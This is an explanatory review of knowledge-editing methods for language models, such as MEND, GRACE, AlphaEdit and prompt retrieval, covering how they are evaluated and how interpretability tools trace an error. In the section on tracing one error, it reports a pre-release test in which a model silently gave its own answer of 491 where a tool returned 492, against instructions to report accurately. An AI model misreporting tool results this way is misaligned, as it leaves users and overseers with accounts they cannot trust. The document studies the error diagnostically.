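MEND trains a second network, the editor, to turn the gradient that fine-tuning would use into a better edit. For a weight matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, that gradient has an unwieldy 100 million entries. But for one token it always has the form δuᵀ, where the vector u holds the layer's inputs and the vector δ holds the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Together, u and δ contain only 20,000 numbers. The editor takes these two vectors as input and returns two new ones, whose product gives the weight change.

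Each step of the editor's training goes as follows:

1. Draw an example edit, a rewording of it and an unrelated input.
2. Compute the gradient for the edit, pass it through the editor and apply the result to the model.
3. Compute 0.1 × L_edit + L_loc. L_edit is the negative log-probability of the right answer to the rewording, and L_loc measures how much the edit changed the output on the unrelated input.
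4. Adjust the editor to lower this total, and return the model to its original weights.

The editor is therefore trained directly for generalisation and locality, whereas any generalisation or locality in ROME comes from the geometry of the keys. This training requires a collection of example edits and, for the largest models tested, up to a day on one graphics processor. Edits are then very fast. MEND processed the 10,000 CounterFact edits in 98 seconds, although they had almost no effect.

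Mitchell and colleagues reported that MEND succeeded on 88% of single edits to GPT-J, counting rewordings, compared with 80% for fine-tuning. They described MEND as the only method that could effectively edit models with more than 10 billion parameters, but on the one model of that size they tested, the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, it succeeded 89% of the time and fine-tuning 87%. The gap was much wider on the 2.8-billion-parameter T5-XL, at 88% against 58%.

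An editor is trained to work with the weights the model has at that time. According to *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023), the editor gets worse as edits move the model away from those weights, and eventually stops working. The survey describes a successor, MALMEN, that can edit thousands of facts at once. *PropMEND* (2025) changes the editor's training objective so that the model can also use a new fact to answer questions that depend on it.

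### Corrections stored beside the network

Several methods avoid accumulated damage by leaving the original weights alone. One of these, SERAC, stores corrections and uses a scope classifier to estimate the probability that a correction applies to the input. If that probability is at least 0.5, a separate network answers instead of the original model.

Mitchell and colleagues tested SERAC with ten corrections at a time on T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model that answers questions. The hard version of the test included questions whose answers follow from a correction (in scope) and similar-looking questions that the correction should not affect (out of scope). SERAC got 91.3% of the in-scope questions right and changed 2.8% of the out-of-scope answers. The next best method, a simple table of stored answers, got 51.5% right.

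Most of SERAC's errors came from misjudging a correction's scope. On the hardest in-scope questions, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time, while the answering network, when given the correction, was right 98.7% of the time. In a fact-checking test, the classifier was right on only 70.6% of the hard out-of-scope claims. Many of these claims depend on numbers, and a summary of a sentence's meaning may be nearly the same for 105,000 deaths as for 111,000.

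*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduces GRACE, a method for correcting a model's errors as they appear. GRACE does not need to be trained on example edits. It attaches a codebook to one layer of the model. Each entry contains a key (the activations that entered the layer when the model made the error), a replacement output for the layer, and a radius. When a new input's activations fall within the radius of the nearest key, GRACE substitutes the stored output. Otherwise the layer works as usual. GRACE finds each stored output with 100 steps of gradient descent.

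GRACE adjusts the radii as new errors arrive. Suppose every entry starts with a radius of 1, and a new error lands 1.5 away from an existing key, so their circles would overlap. If both errors have the same right answer, GRACE widens the existing radius to 2 and adds no entry. If the answers differ, it adds an entry and sets both radii to 0.75, half the distance between the keys.

In the most demanding test, the researchers made 1,392 corrections in a row to a version of GPT-2 XL, replacing invented sentences in short biographies with the real ones from Wikipedia. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability.

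| Method | Corrected sentences | Ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 132.7 | 15.98 |
| Fine-tuning | 28.1 | 1,449 |
| ROME | 103.8 | 30.3 |
| GRACE | 7.1 | 15.84 |

GRACE used 1,341 entries for these corrections, storing most of them one by one, as expected given that each sentence was different. On 1,000 edits to a small question-answering model, it used only 137 entries, because one entry could cover several errors with the same answer.

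### Keeping changes out of the way

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) returned to changing the weights in *AlphaEdit*, but only in directions that preserved facts do not use. Suppose the preserved keys lie in the first two of three dimensions, and the new key is (0.6, 0, 0.8). A ROME edit with C equal to the identity would give the preserved key (1, 0, 0) 60% of the change. AlphaEdit multiplies the change by a projection matrix P, which here sets the first two coordinates of any key to zero. The edit then depends only on the third coordinate, so the output for (1, 0, 0) stays exactly the same. This method could not edit a new subject whose key has a zero in the third position.

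The full formula closely resembles MEMIT's:

Δ = RK′ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K′K′ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, which protects those edits from later ones, and the identity matrix I keeps the change small. Since P does not depend on the edits, the developer computes it once.

Fang and colleagues prove that such a change leaves the values of the preserved keys intact, but in practice the protection is approximate. They represent the model's existing knowledge by the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. A layer has far fewer dimensions than that, so the keys may use every direction at least slightly. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if the keys use it very little, meaning that the relevant eigenvalue is below 0.01.

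The main test compared AlphaEdit with MEMIT on 2,000 CounterFact edits, made in sequence to Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edited statements and 94.2% of the rewordings, and MEMIT on about 65% of each. On facts about nearby subjects, which the edits were not meant to change, the unedited model was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 67.9% after AlphaEdit and 51.6% after MEMIT. AlphaEdit was clearly better, but it still lowered accuracy on these facts by more than 20 points. MEMIT's success also depended on the model. On GPT-J, after the same number of sequential edits, it succeeded on 98.6% of the edited statements and 95.5% of the rewordings.

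### What the newest methods claim to improve

New editing methods are now usually compared with AlphaEdit. *ALOE* (2026) found it the strongest of five established editors overall but uneven across models. On Llama 3.1, its locality fell to between 0.33 and 0.58, on a scale where 1 means no change to unrelated answers. *ALOE* reports much better success and locality for its own method than for AlphaEdit on the newer Qwen3. But the new method's generalisation scores are only 0.217 to 0.472, below those of the best older method on each model, so it seems to gain precision partly by applying edits more narrowly.

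*LOKI* (2026) also restricts changes to unused directions, and adds an algorithm for choosing which layers to edit. AlphaEdit's results at 1,000 edits improved substantially when it used that algorithm. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) tries to make long runs of edits work for new wordings by training the model to prefer one answer over another.

Other recent work extends editing beyond short facts or to another type of model. *AnyEdit++* (2026) edits long passages, including mathematics and code. On three models, it reports the highest average scores for similarity between generated and intended text. *ManiEdit* (2026) makes free-text edits one after another. It reports that accuracy on three tests of general ability stayed close to the original model's, while accuracy under competing methods collapsed. Open-ended material such as poetry remained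 difficult. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts MEMIT to models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right, with no observable loss of general ability.

These papers use different models, datasets and numbers of edits, so their results cannot be ranked against each other. The models are also small by current standards, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

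### Putting the fact in the prompt

The simplest alternative to these methods is to add the correct fact to the prompt. The SERAC paper tested this by using the same classifier to pick the relevant correction, then putting it in the original model's prompt. T5-large often failed to use the correction, answering 48.7% of ordinary in-scope questions correctly, compared with 98.6% for SERAC, and 27.8% of the hard ones, compared with 91.3%.

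That result is weak evidence about current models, which are far larger and extensively trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, answered nearly all of Wu and Xiao's questions correctly once it had the missing definitions. Those definitions were for made-up vocabularies, though, and it may be harder to override a fact that a model has seen many times in training.

Prompting can also do better than editing when changing one fact affects others. *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs* (Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that changes a concept's definition and tests whether the model can identify which things still belong to the concept. MICE, which stores the new definitions and puts the relevant ones in the prompt, did better than methods that change the weights. This makes sense because a model can reason from a definition in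 its prompt, while a weight edit mostly changes what the model recalls about one subject.

The prompt still has to contain the right fact when a question calls for it, the same scope problem that caused most of SERAC's errors. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) trains a selector to find the stored edits relevant to each question. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also retrieves worked examples that show the model how to use the new fact.

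| Approach | Access needed | How to undo a correction | What decides its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit | Weights | Restore saved weights | Overlap between keys |
| MEND | Weights | Restore saved weights | What the editor learned from example edits |
| GRACE | Activations | Delete the entry | Distance from a stored key |
| SERAC | Inputs and outputs | Delete the entry | A trained classifier |
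| Fact in the prompt | Inputs | Delete the text | The search, and how the model uses the text |

An operator who controls the prompt is usually better off supplying the fact there than editing the weights. This works on models whose weights are secret, anyone can read the correction, and deleting it restores the old behaviour exactly. However, the model has to process some extra text each time the fact is needed.

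Weight edits make more sense when the correction has to reach people who download the model, since they get its weights but not the developer's prompts or search system. Wang and colleagues also object that retrieved documents do not update what the model has stored, which is similar to noyb's complaint about ChatGPT. A weight edit at least acts on the stored association, but ROME and its successors are designed to make the new answer more likely, and none of their standard scores measures whether the old answer is gone.

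## Do edited facts hold up in ordinary use?

A developer who corrects a fact wants people to get the new answer however they ask, including in questions that mention the old answer or depend on the new one. But standard tests of editing mostly use short prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in", and rewordings of them.

Many of these tests also show the model part of the answer. Under teacher forcing, the test software supplies each correct token before the model predicts the next one. Suppose an edit should make a model name John Russell Hind as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, but the model still begins with its old answer, "Aubert". The software marks that word wrong, then has the model predict the second word after "John" and the third after "John Russell". If the model gets both right, it scores two out of three, although a user would see only "Aubert". *The Mirage of Model Editing*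 (2025) found that every method scored lower without teacher forcing, and that the weakest methods' scores fell the most.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the same edits in several ways in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*. They put 1,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct with AlphaEdit and two newer editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit. Three of the researchers also helped develop UltraEdit. The last column shows the results when the model answered a multiple-choice question that listed both its old answer and the new one.

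| Editor | New answer, with teacher forcing | New answer, written freely | New answer, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

The test in the middle column is somewhat strict, because it counts a correct answer as wrong if it is worded differently. When a second language model judged the meaning instead, AlphaEdit's score rose to 84.4% but RLEdit's fell to 58.9%. RLEdit's success rate on the same 1,000 edits ranges from 42% to 94%, depending on the test.

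Gu and colleagues use the term surface compliance for a model that writes the new answer but doesn't choose it over the old one. AlphaEdit mostly avoided this. The multiple-choice test is also noisy. In a separate check, the unedited model picked the new answer between 38% and 51% of the time, depending on the order of the options and whether "uncertain" was among them. UltraEdit's lead of under four points over the unedited model could easily be noise of this kind. But the test takes under a minute, while the judging model would take almost 11 hours for the same run without parallel processing.

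### Old answers that come back

After an edit with ROME, Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed "The President of the United States is" with the new answer, Donald Trump, but it went back to Joe Biden when the prompt began with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They tried opening prompts with a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question that contained it.

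| Editor | Success on the plain prompt | Old answer returns after summary | After repetition | After question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 49% | 31% | 29% |
| ROME | 100% | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 73% | 68% | 35% |

These four editors scored 100% on the plain prompt in all three test sets, while some others varied slightly between sets. Xie and colleagues built the sets from cases that had already shown the effect, so the percentages don't estimate how often it happens across all edits. A model may also simply copy a name it has just read. But people mention outdated facts when they ask about them, so an edit has limited value as a repair if it works only when the old answer isn't mentioned.

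Copying is probably only part of the explanation. Xie and colleagues ran the edited model with and without the opening, and moved activations from one run into the other. Moving only the last token's activations in the later layers was enough to make the old answer more likely than the new one. Some attention blocks in those layers raised the old answer's probability, while the MLP blocks lowered it. ROME and its successors change MLPs in earlier layers, so they leave these attention blocks unchanged.

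Gu and colleagues added longer passages to their multiple-choice questions. When the passage supported the old answer, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time, less often than the unedited model (14.0%). Whether this counts against the edit is debatable, since operators usually want a model to follow the documents they give it. A bigger problem for editing is that the unedited model chose the new answer 88.5% of the time when a one-paragraph passage supported it, more often than the AlphaEdit model did without a passage.

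Models that reason before answering can also lose an edit during their reasoning. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026), Ren, Song and colleagues edited a small DeepSeek reasoning model to say that the father of Eteocles was Dagobert, rather than Oedipus as in Greek myth. The model began its reasoning with "Dagobert?", continued with "Wait, no", identified Eteocles as a king of the Franks, and settled on Clovis I. The edit had changed the first name the model produced and had apparently brought in some Frankish history, but the final answer matched neither the edit nor the myth. AlphaEdit succeeded on 43% of single edits to this model, compared with 83% on an ordinary Llama model of the same size.

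### Edits that ignore the word "not"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, suspected that editing methods find shortcuts. These methods look for a small change that produces a chosen output, so they may link a name to a word without changing what the model treats as true. Similarly, an attacker can often make an image classifier give a chosen label by changing a few pixels in ways that mean nothing to a person.

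To test this, researchers made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods, in batches of 100, and then added "not" to the prompts. One edit changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. After that edit, the model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", and complete the same prompt ending in "is not" with something else. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the edited answer after editing with AlphaEdit.

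| Dataset | Prompt ends in "is" | Prompt ends in "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| zsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4% | 4.2% |

The model did just as badly in the reverse test. When Liu and colleagues edited in the statement that her mother language "is not English", the model still tended to answer "English" to the ordinary prompt. On the CounterFact dataset, it gave the negated word 83% of the time.

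This happens partly because of how these editors are designed. A language model reads from left to right, so its activations at the end of the name "Darrieux" cannot depend on any later word. ROME and its successors use those activations as the key, so the key is identical in both prompts and the edited layer returns the same new value whether "is" or "is not" comes next. Only later parts of the network can take the "not" into account.

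In Liu and colleagues' results table, the edited Llama model gave the edited answer to negated Wiki-CounterFact prompts only 4% to 8% of the time. This contradicts their claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. Their main results also lack a comparison with facts the model learned in ordinary training. If the unedited model often completes "The capital of France is not" with "Paris", some of the failures come from a general weakness with negation rather than from editing.

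Liu and colleagues avoided that problem by asking edited models whether the new statement was true or false. On CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the new answer 93.4% of the time after editing with MEMIT, but called the statement true only 37.3% of the time. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 86.0% and 31.2%. The correct reply was always "true", so a model that tends to answer "false" would score badly for reasons unrelated to the edit. Even so, the edited models accepted the new fact less often than the 50% expected from random guessing.

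### Consequences that do not follow

If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, it should also place it in France and say that visitors pay for tickets in euros. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects. *ALOE* names two benchmarks, RippleEdits and ReCoE, that measure whether an edit spreads to related knowledge. Ren and colleagues define portability as the share of questions about related knowledge that an edited model answers correctly, including questions that use another name for the subject or reverse the relation.

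After a single edit with AlphaEdit, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 83% of direct questions correctly but only 10% of the follow-on questions. ROME scored 80% and 9%, and MEMIT 79% and 13%. Because each test followed a single edit, accumulated damage from repeated edits cannot be the cause of the low follow-on scores. The follow-on questions are also fairly hard for a model of this size, which got 48% of them right when ten corrections were stored as text and the relevant ones were included in the prompt.

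Many of these tests use invented facts, which clash with what the model has already learned. A true correction may fit better, so the tests may understate how well editing works. Editing methods can also be trained directly on the consequences of an edit, as PropMEND is.

An edit can also change related answers that it should have left alone. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied both problems on 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. They arranged facts about economics, physics, history and biology in hierarchies, from broad concepts to particular cases, and generated questions about each fact, its reverse and its consequences. They compared AlphaEdit with ReLearn, an unlearning method. Unlearning normally aims to remove information, but here ReLearn also had to replace the old fact with a new one.

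| Failure on open-ended questions | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Old fact remains | 20% | 35% |
| Related facts change by mistake | 35% | 15% |
| Answers contradict each other | 30% | 12% |
| Unrelated knowledge gets worse | 18% | 10% |
| Model follows instructions less well | 22% | 18% |

Editing improved accuracy on the target subject more than unlearning did, raising it to as much as 50% to 60% in economics. Unlearning gained at most 30% but preserved other subjects better. History was the hardest subject to update. Neither method handled reversed questions well. As the researchers added more training examples, answers about the changed fact stopped improving or got worse, and the model kept giving the old answer to the reverse question.

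Some of the gains are weaker than they look. With ten examples, editing reached 25% accuracy on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is no better than guessing because every question had four options. Luo and colleagues count this as a good result from little data because unlearning and LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, each reached 16.7%.

### Long runs of edits

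Facts change, so a developer who relies on edits will have to keep making them. Ren and colleagues applied edits from the zsRE dataset to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one after another and let it write its answers freely. A larger model then judged whether the answers matched the new facts, and its judgments agreed with human ones in 96% of the 250 cases checked.

| Edits made so far | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
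|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 83% |
| 10 | 73% | 74% | 83% |
| 20 | 43% | 73% | 83% |
| 50 | 2% | 75% | 83% |
| 200 | 0% | 73% | 84% |
| 500 | 2% | 71% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Full dataset | 0% | 0% | 69% |

MEMIT succeeded with 10,000 edits to GPT-J when its developers made them in one batch, but it later collapsed somewhere between 500 and 1,000 edits when they were made in sequence. A developer with many corrections should therefore apply them together where the method allows it.

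Editing facts can also damage unrelated skills. Before editing, the DeepSeek reasoning model averaged 53.5% on five sets of mathematics problems. Its score fell to zero after 100 edits with ROME and within ten edits with MEND. With AlphaEdit, it still scored 53.1% after 100 edits, so Ren and colleagues go too far in saying that editing weights consistently damages a model's core abilities. However, Gu and colleagues found that models edited with AlphaEdit scored steadily lower on general benchmarks as the number of edits grew.

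How well AlphaEdit holds up over a sequence of edits also depends on its settings and on the model. With one value of the constant that keeps changes small, it succeeded on 87% of single edits to Llama 3.1 but only 37% after the full sequence of edits. With a value ten times larger, the figures were 65% and 67%. On Llama 2 and an older Mistral model, sequential editing failed almost completely with both values.

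Editing the same fact repeatedly can make later edits less reliable. Gu and colleagues changed 1,000 facts, changed them again to a different answer, and then changed them back. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the intended answer 79.4% of the time after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third. Gu and colleagues describe the loss as permanent. A developer who has kept the original weights can return to them, but would then have to redo every other edit since.

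Several newer methods are designed for long runs of edits, including *HoReN* (2026), which uses a form of retrieval, and *EvoEdit* (2025), which makes successive edits from free text. Their results deserve the same scrutiny as those of older methods, since RLEdit and UltraEdit were also designed for long runs and both did poorly when the model had to choose between the old and new answers.

### How a small change might spread

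Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the damage. They collect a layer's activations for n inputs and find the perpendicular directions along which these vary, from the most variable to the least. The typical size of the activations along direction k is σ_k/√n, where σ_k is the direction's singular value. If an edit shifts the activations by c_k along that direction, the relative change is

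R_k = √n · |c_k| / σ_k

Suppose activations typically vary by 10 along one direction and by 0.01 along another, and an edit shifts both by 0.1. That shift is 1% of the usual variation along the first direction but ten times that along the second. In layer 30 of the Llama 3.1 model, the largest singular value is more than 100 million times the smallest, so even a very small shift can exceed the usual variation along some directions. If successive edits all shift activations the same way, R_k grows in proportion to the number of edits. The distorted activations then pass into later layers, where they may change answers to unrelated questions.

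The formula is simple arithmetic and certainly holds. It is harder to show that large values of R_k cause a model to fail, because the network may not use its least variable directions. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and call their account a hypothesis that others could disprove.

Some of the measurements do not fit well with the explanation that damage from an edit spreads from layer to layer. After one edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, R_k was above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions at each of six layers. Yet the model still worked, and AlphaEdit kept working long after ROME had failed. On Llama-2-13B, the average shift at layer 30 was 9.36 or 9.37 for four different editors, but five layers later it was at most 0.12. Damage that spreads this way should not shrink so sharply, so the measurements may partly reflect something other than the edits.

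They also report that large relative changes accompanied worse performance during long runs. The rank correlation between relative change and success on edited facts was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit. Relative change tends to grow and success tends to fall with every edit, so the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

A different measurement separates the editors better. Ren and colleagues compared the ten most variable directions before and after editing, on a scale from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (close alignment). After 50 edits with ROME, the score was 0.03 and the model had stopped working. After AlphaEdit had gone through the full dataset, the score was still 0.96. Collapse seems to coincide more with changes to a layer's main directions than with large relative shifts in its weakest ones.

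### A lookup against nine editors

The ICML study's main test compared nine methods that change or add weights with Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR). SCR stores corrections as text, finds the ones relevant to a question and puts them in the prompt. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after all the zsRE edits.

| Method | Edited questions | Rewordings | Follow-on questions | Unrelated questions |
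|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 14.3% |
| ROME, MEMIT or MEND | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.6% | 8.4% |
| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 10.9% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 46.4% | 16.0% |

GRACE stores its corrections outside the network, and they almost never took effect when a question was reworded. SCR had the best average score in every setting, including on two larger models with 13 and 14 billion parameters, but it did not have the best score on every measure. For single edits to Qwen3-14B, for example, ROME got 68.5% of the edited questions right and SCR got 49.3%. Ren and colleagues' claim that SCR beat every weight-changing method in all conditions is therefore true only of the averages.

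Ren and colleagues must have scored the last column by comparing answers with the dataset's own, which differs from their definition of locality. If they had checked whether answers stayed the same, an unedited model would have scored 100%. In a stricter check for identical text after the full sequence of edits, SCR left 46% of unrelated answers unchanged, compared with 1.3% for AlphaEdit, 67% for WISE (which stores edits in extra weights) and 100% for GRACE. SCR keeps the weights intact, but irrelevant text in the prompt can still change an answer. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) discusses the wider dispute over how to score locality.

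The comparison was also uneven for reports of events, which contain several facts each. Ren and colleagues gave SCR the full text but gave the weight editors short facts that GPT-4o had extracted from it. In one of the examples they gave GPT-4o to follow, a man founds a company in Bergen and appoints a chief executive, but the extracted facts leave out Bergen. On the Llama 3.1 model, SCR answered 53% of the questions about events and AlphaEdit answered 14%. Some of that gap may come from details missing from the extracted facts.

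In the most informative experiment, Ren and colleagues combined the two approaches by giving SCR's retrieved text to models they had already edited. After the full sequence of edits, the model edited with AlphaEdit answered 26.8% of the follow-on questions correctly with SCR, compared with 46.4% for the original model with SCR. Both models had the same kind of help from the prompt, so the edits apparently made the model worse at using it.

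Weight editing does give faster answers. SCR took about 1.7 seconds per question and AlphaEdit 0.8, but each AlphaEdit edit took about 14 seconds to make, so 100 edits would save time overall only after roughly 1,700 questions. On a phone, or in a service that answers millions of questions, SCR's extra delay could matter more than AlphaEdit's lower accuracy. Some models also have to run without a database.

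SCR's accuracy also depended on how many corrections it retrieved. With 1,000 stored facts, it answered 76% of edited questions correctly when it put only the closest match in the prompt and 91% when it included the closest five. Storing more facts hardly slowed it down, but Ren and colleagues didn't test it with millions of facts, which would be harder.

### Facts, behaviour and skills

Every repair in these studies changes a fact or adds a reported event. The studies don't test repairs to behaviour, such as flattering users, or to skills, such as long division. Retrieval works well for facts because a sentence can state a fact completely. A sentence can also state a rule of behaviour, but the model may not follow it, and a line in the prompt is unlikely to give a model a skill it lacks.

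The poor results for fine-tuning don't carry over to behaviour either. Ren and colleagues tested two fine-tuning methods, and both scored at or near zero after the full zsRE sequence on the Llama 3.1 model. Each method trained the model repeatedly, on one fact at a time. A developer who wants to change a behaviour would normally train on many varied examples together, and could include examples of what should stay the same.

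## Can interpretability tools find the cause of an error?

Most repair methods do not explain why a network gave a wrong answer. Arachne finds suspicious weights and AlphaEdit overwrites an association, but neither shows how the error arose. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network produces its outputs. Developers can use their methods to search the input, the network's parts or the training data for the cause of an error.

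Suppose a classifier has learned to associate cows with grass, and it labels a photo of a dog in a field as a cow. The grass caused the error, in the sense that the classifier would have labeled the photo "dog" without it. The weights that hold the association also caused the error, and so did the training photos that produced the association. A tool that finds one of these causes can easily miss the others.

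### The part of the input that mattered

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how much it affected the network's answer. The simplest version uses the gradient of a class's logit with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the logit would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Another version multiplies that gradient by the pixel's value.

Gradients can rank pixels differently from gradients multiplied by the pixel values. Suppose a tiny network computes the logit for "cow" as 3x₁ − x₂, and the pixels are x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.8. The gradients are 3 and −1, so the first pixel seems to matter most. Multiplying them by the pixel values gives 0.3 and −0.8, which makes the second pixel seem to matter most.

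For an ordinary error, nobody knows the true cause, so researchers can't check whether a map is right. They instead test the tools on networks with known faults. Adebayo (2022), in *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, sorted the bugs that ordinary training can produce into categories and tested whether several explanation methods exposed them. The methods were poor at revealing that a network relied on a spurious signal, such as the grass in the cow example, and they could not identify training examples with wrong labels. Practitioners also had trouble debugging networks with them. The failure on wrong labels is not very surprising, because a map of a dog photo would probably highlight the dog whether the network had learned to call it a dog or a cow.

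In *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper built a benchmark from trojans (backdoors planted in a network) to measure whether a tool helps a person discover the trigger. Casper tested 16 attribution methods, the family that includes saliency maps, on images that contained the trigger. Most of them consistently did no better than an edge detector, a simple filter that marks the outlines in an image and ignores the network.

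Attribution methods also need an image that triggers the fault, which a developer looking for unknown faults doesn't have. Feature synthesis avoids this by generating images that provoke a strong response from the network, which a person can then check for anything odd. Casper introduced two such techniques, which were the most useful on the benchmark. Even so, no technique helped people identify the trojan in more than half of the eight-option questions. A 50% success rate is well above the 12.5% expected from guessing, but a developer with a real fault has no list of options to choose from.

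A developer with a known failure has a failing input, so the comparison with the edge detector is the more worrying result for repair. The developer can also test directly whether part of the input caused the error by changing that part and running the network again.

### Tracing one error through the network

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated an error that turned up while Anthropic was testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the tool's result as 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although its instructions told it to report results accurately.

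The model could have misread the tool's output, or it could have ignored it and produced its own answer. Activation patching is the standard way to test explanations like these. Researchers run the model on the original problem and on an altered version with a different answer, say 385. They then rerun the original, but overwrite the activations of one part of the network with those from the altered run. If the output moves toward 385, that part carries information about the answer. The causal tracing behind ROME is a version of this method.

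Patching every part separately takes a lot of computation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes an estimate that takes less, which multiplies the difference between a part's two activations by the gradient of the output. This estimate can be wrong when the output doesn't change linearly with the activation. Suppose a part's activation a rises from 0 to 2 and the output is max(0, a − 1), so the true effect is 1. The gradient is 0 at one end and 1 at the other, which gives an estimate of 0 or 2. EAP-IG averages the gradient from 0 to 2, which gives the correct estimate of 0.5 × 2 = 1.

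Researchers also have to decide what counts as a part. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a separate network that turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Training adjusts W, b and c so that, for any input, only a few entries of f are nonzero and these are enough to reconstruct x approximately. Each entry of f is a feature, which a researcher or another model labels based on the texts that activate it most.

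Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated how strongly each SAE feature affected the model's answer of 491 and drew the results as an attribution graph. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model processed the question, before it called the tool. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both contributed to the final answer, but the 91 feature had the stronger effect. The model had apparently represented the tool's result correctly, but its own earlier answer outweighed it.

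A graph like this explains one answer to one prompt, and it depends on how well the SAE rebuilds the activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that SAEs leave part of the activations unexplained, and that one feature can split into several or absorb another. They argue for going back to neurons, if they are read inside the MLP, before its second half mixes them. The circuits they found this way were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP's outputs.

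One test of circuits uses grammar. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is", and this preference is measured as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Suppose the preference is 4 in the full model and 0 when every neuron is fixed at its average. If the preference is 3.6 when only the neurons outside the circuit are fixed, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. If it is 0.4 when only the neurons in the circuit are fixed, the circuit's completeness score is 0.4/4, or 0.1, where lower is better.

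On Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. In a second test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step from city to state, and steering these neurons changed the answer. This could be useful for debugging, since a wrong answer may come from picking the wrong state or from recalling the wrong capital for the right state.

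### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

A part of a model can be essential to a task because the model needs it for everything. Li and Subramani tested for this on six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task by keeping the highest-scoring 10% of the model's parts. They defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

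They measured consistency as the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set a circuit's activations to zero and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing other tasks' circuits. Where the table gives two figures, the first comes from EAP-IG and the second from RelP, another gradient-based method.

| | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
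|---|---|---|
| Parts in each model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Consistency (median) | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit | 0.7 points, 5.4 points | much larger |

The coarse circuits are consistent but hardly specific. With EAP-IG, removing an unrelated task's circuit damaged addition, or any other task, almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. The circuits of two different tasks shared 56% of their combined parts on average, mostly MLP blocks, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task shared only 23%. The circuit therefore depended more on the method than on the task, which is a serious problem for treating a circuit as the cause of an error.

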